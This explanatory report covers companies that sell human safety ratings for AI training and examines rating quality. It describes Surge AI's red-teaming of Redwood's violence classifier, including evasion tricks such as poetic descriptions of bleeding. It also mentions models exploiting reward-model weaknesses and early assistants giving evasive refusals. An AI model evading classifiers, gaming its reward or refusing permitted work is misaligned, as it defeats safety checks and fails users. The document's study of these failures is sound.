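# Companies that sell human ratings for AI safety training, and whether they depend on human feedback staying necessary

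## How human ratings are used in safety training

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any document, from a recipe to a threat, but it does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further. The part of this training called safety fine-tuning shapes what the model refuses, how it handles risky requests and how honest it is, and much of it has relied on people reading and judging the model's answers.

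Developers often find raters through an outside company, called a rating provider, that recruits, instructs, checks and pays them on the developer's behalf. Safety ratings are one of several things these providers sell. Models can now do some of the judging, so it is unclear how long that part of the business will last. The answer depends partly on what developers do with the ratings.

The best-known method for using ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. Raters in RLHF mostly compare responses instead of writing ideal ones, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one from scratch. Safety and tone are also hard to pin down as a single correct answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

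### One comparison, from prompt to changed model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project at Peking University, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B answers the question and is fuller and better organized. A rater who is asked which response is less harmful picks A.

A person's choice between two answers to the same question is called a preference label. Developers need thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to give higher scores to the responses people chose than to the ones they rejected.

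A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Here exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. Suppose the reward model scores the refusal at 1.2 and the fuller answer at 0.2. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a rater would choose the refusal is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%.

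The loss for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the refusal and 1.31 if the rater chose the fuller answer. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over all the labels. If many raters saw this pair and 73% chose the refusal, the best-fitting scores would differ by about 1. If the raters split evenly, the scores would be equal, so more disagreement among raters means a smaller gap between the scores.

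The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%, so a reward model trained only on comparisons can rank two answers without determining whether the better one is safe enough to show anyone.

Raters take no part in the next stage. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, training may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving the answers.

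If all goes well, the changed model refuses the serial killer question, along with many dangerous questions that no rater saw. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes using 137,000 prompts from rated conversations at this stage and adding 369,000 that a language model had written. The reward model scored the answers to all of them.

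Dai and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times. Raters judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers to a set of test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The drop is good evidence that the method works. But the starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and readily produced harmful answers, and the team put together its own test prompts, so the result is a poor guide to how much the same labor would reduce harmful answers from a current model.

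### Two qualities, two ratings

If raters are asked which response to the serial killer question is more *helpful*, the better response becomes B, because it does what the user wanted. A rater who must give one overall verdict has to resolve that conflict alone, and another rater may resolve it differently.

Dai and colleagues had raters first mark each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The raters then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The instructions for *BeaverTails* (2023), a sibling dataset, likewise call for one ranking by safety and another that leaves safety out.

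The team trained two scoring models on the two rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The safe and unsafe marks gave the harm score a fixed zero, which comparisons alone cannot supply, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. The team then trained the language model to score as high as possible on helpfulness while keeping its average harm score under a limit. The weight on harm rose when the model went over the limit and fell when it was comfortably under.

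The team also tried a simpler method, in which raters gave each pair of first-round responses one overall label. Raters agreed with each other less often, and the resulting model was clearly more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness. Some researchers still want both kinds of label. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents 166,800 preference records, which include separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness as well as single verdicts that weigh one against the other.

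Ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict sharply. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected separate sets of comparisons for the two qualities, beginning with 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Those trained mainly on helpfulness, for example, rated the more harmful answer higher more often than not. Training on a mixture of both sets largely solved this problem for the reward models.

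Many early versions of the assistants trained on human ratings recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this partly to how easy harmlessness is to learn, since "I can't answer that" is enough for a very good score. The other cause was that raters, who tried to provoke the model in the harmlessness conversations, were asked to choose the *more harmful* of two responses at each turn. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the harm or tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's own, raters were instructed to prefer thoughtful harmless responses over evasive ones.

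The raters had done what Anthropic asked. A developer that buys ratings is also buying the consequences of its own instructions.

### InstructGPT, the 2022 template

Most descriptions of RLHF go back to InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that was the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the models in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a rating provider.

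OpenAI's researchers screened candidates in four ways. They compared the candidates' flags on sensitive text with their own, compared rankings of model responses in the same way, graded the candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Nineteen raters later answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

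Their work fed a three-step procedure:

1. Raters wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's existing model, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 training prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The rankings trained the reward model. Ranking is an economical way to collect comparisons, since four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.
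3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels at all.

Raters then preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Even an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size produced answers that raters preferred to GPT-3's.

InstructGPT's approach to safety was rather loose. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, and reversed that order only in the final tests, because teaching a model when to refuse raised design problems that Ouyang and colleagues left for later. The researchers first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content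 or denigrated a protected group.

The practices described above are now dated, but they are unusually well documented. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and gather data, reports that OpenAI published nothing further about hiring or preparing raters for GPT-4 and later work. Training methods have also changed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, with RLHF as one component. Much of the newer effort goes into reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer instead of a human rater. The makers of the most complex models do not publish their full procedures, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much human rating goes into them.

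### Four jobs under one name

"Human feedback" covers at least four kinds of work, and people often run them together.

| Use of human judgment | What people do | What the developer gets | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Write a good response to a prompt | Text for the model to imitate | Feeds training |
| Preference labels | Choose between responses, or rank them | Data for a reward model | Feeds training |
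| Red teaming | Deliberately try to make the model misbehave | Failures to train against | Feeds training |
| Evaluation | Judge the responses of a finished model | A measure of how safe or useful it is | Checks the result |

Red teaming, writing examples, ranking responses and evaluating the finished model are easy to confuse because the same people often do several of these jobs. Anthropic's raters attacked the model and labeled its responses in the same conversation, producing both red-teaming data and preference labels. OpenAI's raters wrote examples, ranked responses and then judged the finished model, InstructGPT, which raises the concern that they were grading it on their own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by hiring a second group who had produced none of the training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

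Red teaming can also supply material for evaluation. In the Peking University project, Dai and colleagues attacked the model themselves, starting in the second round, when it already handled most of the existing safety prompts. They added prompts from successful attacks to the training data and set aside a tenth of each round's prompts for testing.

Human ratings can be used to evaluate a model without being used to train it. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, four raters with two to three years' experience in safety evaluation scored responses for safety and helpfulness to check the training. They compared three versions of each model on 30 prompts, far fewer than the 33,000 used for InstructGPT's reward model. One research study doesn't show what a large developer does before a release, but a developer could plausibly stop using human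 labels for training, keep them for evaluation, and buy far fewer of them.

According to Lambert, model-written example answers have already largely replaced human-written ones, except on the hardest problems. Academic studies find that preference labels from models perform about as well as human ones, but the leading developers still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models can do much of the scoring cheaply, but people still have to create the tests and the reference answers.

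## What a rating provider sells

A developer could hire raters itself, and some have partly done so. OpenAI's researchers screened the roughly 40 contractors used for InstructGPT themselves. Anthropic also looked for raters and worked on its own tools before it turned to Surge AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2021. According to an undated case study on Surge AI's website, Anthropic found it laborious to find people who could judge a language model's writing and hard to build quality control, and developing labeling software took time away from research. Surge AI says Anthropic had also looked at several other labeling companies and struggled to get the quality it needed from them.

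The case study is marketing and contains no error rates or prices, but it includes an endorsement from Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder. Other customers describe similar trouble. In a testimonial on another page, a customer that Surge AI identifies as OpenAI says its engineers had been spending half their time managing contractors.

### The parts of the service

A rating provider's first service is recruiting. It advertises, tests applicants, checks their credentials and pays them, often in several countries. Without a provider, a developer would have to do all of this and also replace people who left. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Surge AI's workforce at about 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees. With a pool that size, a company can choose people who suit the job. For a project on detecting violent text, Surge AI found that the best raters had a background in creative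 writing, some understanding of machine learning and the patience to keep attacking a model that rarely failed.

Raters also need written guidelines for judging and some training in how to apply them. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that was the client on the violence project, wanted to detect violence towards a living person or animal. Someone had to decide whether a slap on the arm was violent and whether a zombie counted as a living person. A provider can spot such questions, propose answers and test whether raters have understood them. Otherwise the developer's researchers have to write the guidelines and answer raters' questions themselves.

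The developer can't hand over all of this work, because it has to decide what its own chatbot should refuse. But providers do make some of the rules. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes a Surge AI spreadsheet for raters working on Anthropic's models. Raters could use Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. Anthropic said Surge AI had drawn up the list without its involvement.

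Rating software shows each rater a prompt and the responses, then records the rater's choice and any reason given. For red teaming, it must also connect to the client's model so raters can see immediately whether an attack worked. A developer can build this software itself and still buy the labor from a provider. For example, Surge AI lets Anthropic connect its own tools for long-running jobs.

Providers commonly check quality by mixing in items with known answers, giving the same item to several raters, and having a more experienced person review the results. Without these checks, the developer's own staff would have to reread samples and track each rater's record. Surge AI advertises "human/AI algorithms" for quality control but doesn't explain how they work, so a careful buyer still has to test a sample of the labels.

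Red teaming is a separate skill, because the rater has to invent new ways to make the model fail. Developers can do it themselves, as researchers at Peking University did, but a small team tends to try the attacks it already knows. An outside pool has more people with more varied ideas.

Providers also sell rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading responses to one task. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, reports that Surge AI's experts write rubrics, compare responses and explain their choices. If a user tells a chatbot that they have taken too many painkillers, a rubric might give points for urging them to call emergency services immediately and for asking whether anyone is with them, and take points away for guessing at a safe dose. A model can apply the same rubric to thousands of responses, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. Without a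 provider, the developer would need to find its own doctors to write the criteria.

Customers also pay for speed. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, says on Surge AI's website that collecting human data now feels closer to "launching a job on a cluster" (a group of computers that researchers share). A provider can move raters from one client's project to another's, while a developer with its own raters would have to recruit for each new project or pay people to wait between projects.

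Collecting comparisons is the only one of these services that depends directly on developers wanting preference labels. A provider can use the same recruiting, software and quality checks to sell rubrics or red teaming.

### A safety job from order to delivery

In an invented example, a developer wants its chatbot to handle questions about household chemicals better. It collects 5,000 prompts, generates two responses to each, and asks a provider to have three raters judge which response in each pair is safer. It also supplies two pages of rules and 250 extra comparisons whose answers its researchers have already agreed on.

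The provider begins with a pilot of 100 comparisons. Raters disagree about responses that warn users never to mix bleach with ammonia. Some consider the warning safer because it could prevent an accident, while others worry that it tells a malicious user what to mix. The developer decides that any warning found on a product's label counts as safe. The provider adds this rule to the guidelines and gives the raters a short test.

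In the main job, the provider mixes the 250 comparisons that have known answers into the other 5,000 and collects three ratings for each, or 15,750 in total. With 50 raters, that is 315 ratings each, about 15 of them on comparisons with known answers. At four minutes a rating, each rater works for 21 hours.

The known answers help the provider find careless raters. It sets the pass mark at 11 out of 15. Someone who guesses at random has about a 6% chance of passing, while someone who is right nine times out of ten has about a 99% chance. Two raters fail, so the provider has other people redo their 600 ratings of the developer's comparisons.

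Now suppose that each remaining rater picks the answer the developer would want 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The results for the 5,000 comparisons would be roughly as follows:

| How the three raters chose | Share of comparisons | Number |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three correct | 72.9% | 3,645 |
| Two correct, one wrong | 24.3% | 1,215 |
| One correct, two wrong | 2.7% | 135 |
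| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5 |

A majority vote would get 140 comparisons wrong, compared with about 500 for a single rater. The provider then has a senior reviewer check the 1,350 comparisons on which the raters disagreed. A perfect reviewer would correct 135 of the 140 errors, leaving the five on which every rater was wrong.

In practice, raters' mistakes are often related. If the developer hadn't settled the bleach question, many raters might have misread the rules in the same way. They would then have agreed with each other, so the reviewer would never have seen those comparisons.

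Finally, the provider delivers a file with the prompts, the responses, each rater's choice and reasons, and the reviewer's decisions. The developer checks a sample before accepting the file. Keeping all three raters' choices is useful because the reward model can learn from a two-to-one split that the responses were close in quality.

Surge AI's job for Redwood Research followed a similar path from specification to delivery, but Redwood was buying attacks on its classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The classifier gave each passage a score for violence, and raters had to write passages that a person would recognize as violent but that scored below 5%. Euphemisms and double negatives failed. One approach that worked was to mention that a character had to press a button to avoid being crushed, then add only that the timer ran out. Another was to describe bleeding in poetic language.

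Surge AI reports that it gave Redwood tens of thousands of examples, which Redwood used to retrain the classifier. Surge AI expected the next round to be much harder because the old tricks would probably stop working. A developer can reuse a good set of comparisons for as long as its rules stay the same, but red-teaming attacks go out of date once a classifier has been successfully retrained on them. That gives the client a reason to order more, although Surge AI doesn't report how much more reliable the classifier became.

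### What raters have to decide

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page set of safety guidelines that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. Surge AI had last updated it in July 2024. The magazine's examples include several pairs of similar requests that call for different treatment:

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
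| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
| A request for instructions on making a 3D gun | Questions about how guns are manufactured and how they compare |
| A request for an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda | A request for a good joke about gay people, if the joke isn't insulting |

The two questions about office buildings differ by only a couple of words. A burglar could easily ask the second one, so most of the protection comes from requiring the answer to be general. A rater has to decide whether each response is general enough, and no manual can give rules that cover every case.

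Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labor, told Inc. that raters must also guess whether the user is curious or dangerous. OpenAI's "potentially harmful" question had posed a similar problem. Futurism adds that a rule against encouraging anything illegal is vague when laws differ between countries. Le Bonniec thinks rating work challenges the idea that annotators are unskilled.

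Other rules were much simpler. Raters had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety, a rule le Bonniec criticized. The chatbot was never allowed to give medical advice and was supposed to refer the user to a healthcare professional.

The medical rule now looks dated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's training and testing, includes results on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions. When a developer changes a rule like this, some old preference labels become wrong, because a refusal that raters preferred under the old guidelines may no longer be the better answer. The developer then needs new judgments, even if the old raters made no mistakes.

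Surge AI told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It said the examples were deliberately provocative because models have to learn what danger looks like. The document may well have been that old, but it was last updated only a year before the article. Its introduction also says that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and warns against marking too much as unsafe. That reads like advice to working raters, though raters could have been part of internal research. Inc. doesn't connect the rules to a particular client's model, so they are better evidence of the kinds of decisions raters face than of how any chatbot behaves today.

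### Four kinds of company

Surge AI and its competitor Scale AI are best known for managed services, in which the provider runs the job and delivers finished data. Much of that work is specific to one client. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* mentions at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects that Scale AI had left in public documents.

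Mercor and Handshake run expert marketplaces. Mercor began as a recruiting company and Handshake as a job network for students, and both now find professionals or graduate students for AI developers. They mainly offer access to people who are hard to find, such as doctors who can write a rubric on overdoses.

Prolific runs a panel of people who take part in studies, and academic researchers have used it for years. The customer chooses participants by traits such as age or country and usually designs the task. A panel is useful when an AI developer wants to know how opinions vary, for instance whether people in different countries find the same joke insulting. It is less suited to a job that requires raters to learn an 83-page manual.

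Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996, is an older kind of crowdwork company. These companies grew by splitting large jobs into short tasks, such as transcribing speech or judging search results, and giving them to very large numbers of people. They can still supply work in many languages and in large volumes, but comparing two long answers to a medical question takes more skill than most of the tasks they were built for.

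| Type | Examples | What the developer mainly buys | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Surge AI, Scale AI | Finished ratings or attacks | Set the policy and check the results |
| Expert marketplace | Mercor, Handshake | Access to vetted specialists | Define the work and often direct it |
| Participant panel | Prolific | A chosen sample of people | Design the task and check the answers |
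| Older crowdwork firm | Appen | Large volumes of short tasks | Break the work into simple pieces |

The categories overlap. Surge AI, for example, sells both managed contracts and usage-based access to its platform, according to Sacra. A developer can also use several types at once, such as specialists to write rubrics and a panel to find out whether the public agrees with them.

### What developers disclose

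Anthropic is fairly clear about what it uses outside raters for, but not about how much it uses them. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, it writes that "data work platforms" supply workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (red teaming). It also commits to fair pay and safe working practices. The two-sentence passage on these workers doesn't name any providers or include pay rates or the number of raters or ratings.

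Later cards don't seem to have added anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, covered the next version's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences in the section on how Anthropic trained the model.

The card for Claude 4, released in 2025, already contained the same description of the workers' three tasks. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes that description word for word. Because this is standard text repeated from one model to the next, it shows that Anthropic still buys human ratings, but not whether the company is buying more or fewer.

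Anthropic's card for Claude 4 listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources of training data. The equivalent sentence in the card for Fable 5.1 lists public and private datasets and synthetic data (data that models generate), but not labeling services or contractors. Anthropic may now rely less on human data, or it may count that data among its private datasets.

When Stanford's researchers asked Anthropic for more detail, it said that its human-generated data came from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that anything further was proprietary. The researchers gave it no points for disclosure of its main sources, current instructions or labor practices, though they acknowledged that it had published significant information about worker protections.

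The European Union requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, using a form with separate sections for public datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The form has no section for human ratings, so it is a poor tool for measuring them. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the relevant entry is under "other sources", where the company writes that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks. Its only example is work with experienced professionals on realistic office tasks. OpenAI mentions safety in the section on synthetic data, as one of the areas in which models may generate training examples. These two short entries are consistent with a shift from human to machine-made safety data, but they are weak evidence for one.

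Google is more specific about the type of data. Its July 2026 summary for Gemini (Google, 2026) lists "human-preference data" among the material it used after the first stage of training, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* contains the same phrase. Neither passage separates preferences about safety from preferences about style or usefulness.

Some summaries are missing. Kieran Maynard, who compiled the filings into a dataset, had found summaries on the EU's form for eleven models from seven organizations by July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta had each filed at least one, while Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had filed none. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models whose required summaries its researchers couldn't find.

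Contract workers at Meta told reporters that they review real people's conversations with the company's chatbots to help improve its AI (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). This job is rather different from comparing two prepared responses. The workers think users are a little too willing to share private information with the chatbots.

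## What makes a safety rating good

A rater can score well on accuracy, consistency and agreement with other raters while producing labels that don't help the developer identify dangerous responses. If 90% of the responses in a batch are safe, a rater who marks every one "safe" without reading any of them will be right 90% of the time. The rater would also give the same labels if shown the batch again, and would agree with a careful colleague on about nine items in ten.

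"Good" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own check:

| Property | Meaning | How a provider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rater gives the same item the same label twice | Show raters some earlier items again |
| Agreement | Different raters give the same item the same label | Have several people rate each item |
| Accuracy | The label fits the guidelines or the facts | Mix in items with known answers |
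| Validity | The label reflects a real judgment about the thing being asked | Reword items, or interview raters about their reasons |

A rating can have one of these properties and lack another. Raters who all misread the bleach rule in the same way would agree without being accurate. Two people who sincerely differ over whether a joke is insulting may each stick to their own answer every time they see it, so their ratings are consistent and valid even though they don't agree. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can apply that meaning consistently but still be answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

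### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement rates make raters look better than they are when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of items safe, and they agree on 88% of items. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, both would have said "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have said "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which means the raters' agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect.

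In a batch of 100 items, for example, the two raters agree that 84 are safe and 4 are unsafe. Each rater flags 10 items as unsafe, but the other flags only 4 of those 10. The rater who marks everything safe would agree with either of them 90% of the time, more than the 88% they agree with each other, but would have a kappa of zero.

Other statistics correct for chance differently. Gwet's AC1, for example, gives much higher values when one label is rare, and is about 0.85 for the same two raters. A provider that advertises an agreement score should therefore say which statistic it used and how common each label was.

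Chance agreement is easier to calculate for preference labels, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that the separate group they hired for testing agreed about 77% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its raters. Those rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26. They aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI compared raters with other raters and Anthropic compared them with researchers. Both sets of figures date from 2022, so they are weak evidence about the raters developers hire today.

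Both companies still got better assistants from these labels. A reward model can learn even when many labels are wrong, as long as the errors are in different directions, because they partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of raters to score 900 texts for overall quality and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Nearly all the raters were paying attention, since they scored a planted response to a different prompt below the response next to it more than 97% of the time. Raters also agreed well with each other, with AC1 values from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

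But the overall scores fell sharply when a model refused a reasonable request and only a little when it got a fact wrong. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers carefully annotated a sample themselves and found that the raters had missed factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals do.

The planted responses also exposed a problem with validity. Raters marked them as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression that a response is bad and then find errors to match. Raters asked about facts may be reporting that impression instead.

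It is harder to say who is wrong about safety. In a project led from Google, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and had every rater judge every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater was counted as finding the conversation unsafe. They then dropped 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

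A safety expert had also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five other experts had verified the label. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts saw a danger and the majority didn't, and in the other 4% the majority saw one and the experts didn't.

Majority voting probably accounts for some of the gap between these experts' labels and the raters' labels. If 40% of raters see a danger in a conversation, the majority label is still "safe". A developer might overlook this and count every difference as a rater's mistake, because the experts write the guidelines for Google's raters.

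### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES on the assumption that raters from different backgrounds can legitimately disagree about what is safe. Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups, while DICES has 104 even after some were excluded.

Raters' backgrounds seem to affect their safety ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race and ethnicity made no clear difference alone but did in combination with other factors. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A team as young as InstructGPT's may therefore give stricter labels than an older one, even if both teams are careful.

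However, background explains only a small part of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to plainly dangerous, and chose a final set of mostly borderline cases. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which objects the academic literature documents in self-harm incidents.

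Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, and those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

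A rater's own past ratings were much more informative. Li and colleagues showed 100 of one person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. This suggests that people have personal standards that their demographics don't capture. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything high is easier to predict from their own ratings than from the group's.

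Personal standards like these give developers another reason to keep each rater's label instead of only the majority label. Deciding whose judgment should count is a separate question about values.

### Are the ratings preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that before deciding how to combine people's preferences, a developer needs to know whether the ratings express preferences at all. They think researchers have skipped this step. They draw on six decades of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave close to random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. People also choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

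The researchers sort ratings into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter.
- A *constructed preference* is a view that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a misread task or a lapse of attention.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater actually values, though the view may not be fully settled.

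They propose telling these apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and comparing a rater's scores on related items. None of these tests would catch the rater who always reads "helpful" as "comforting". Detecting that takes interviews or comparisons between groups of raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers, some people happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but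 unsettled preference.

It's hard to see what stable opinion the "Hello" scores could reflect. But the researchers looked only at cases with a large gap, so the 25 non-attitudes don't show how common such ratings are overall. They also identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, a test that greetings were almost bound to fail.

The rewording test used seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. A single researcher judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and on these, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version, which is strong evidence of carelessness or confusion in that one case. It is less certain that the prompts were equivalent, because only one researcher judged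 them and raters on average gave one reactor prompt 80 and the other 65.

The overall rates of inconsistency need more careful interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues count any gap of 15 points or more between the scores of similar items as inconsistent, which gives 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). But the PluriHarms figure covers all seven pairs of prompts, including four in which the researchers expected different scores. For instance, a request for pupils' personal details should score higher than a question about how a school records grades. By the rules in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps were sensible distinctions in the expected direction.

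The PRISM figures are also unstable. In an appendix, the same similarity cutoff yields 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. A pool that large may well include different answers to the same question, which a rater should score differently.

### The 18.6% result

In the paper, removing the more inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, rather than repeating or rewording questions. They then divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

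They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half made the verdicts stricter.

The size of the effect is unclear. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the researchers used only the more consistent raters, and on 11 (7%) when they used only the less consistent ones. The headline figure may be the sum of the two, or the researchers may have calculated it from fewer prompts.

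More seriously, the ratio can penalize careful raters. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that run from mild to severe. One rater scores all five 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their scores vary equally across the rest of the dataset, the second rater counts as more inconsistent. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to differ in severity, so the second rater may be reading them more closely. This could also explain why "inconsistent" raters seem lenient, since a rater who distinguishes between the prompts in an alarming theme will give some of them low scores.

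The result shows that the choice of raters can decide borderline cases, at least in a dataset made up mostly of them. It doesn't show that the discarded ratings weren't preferences, or that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. They also found that most raters' scores varied less within themes than chance would predict, so the typical rater was far from random.

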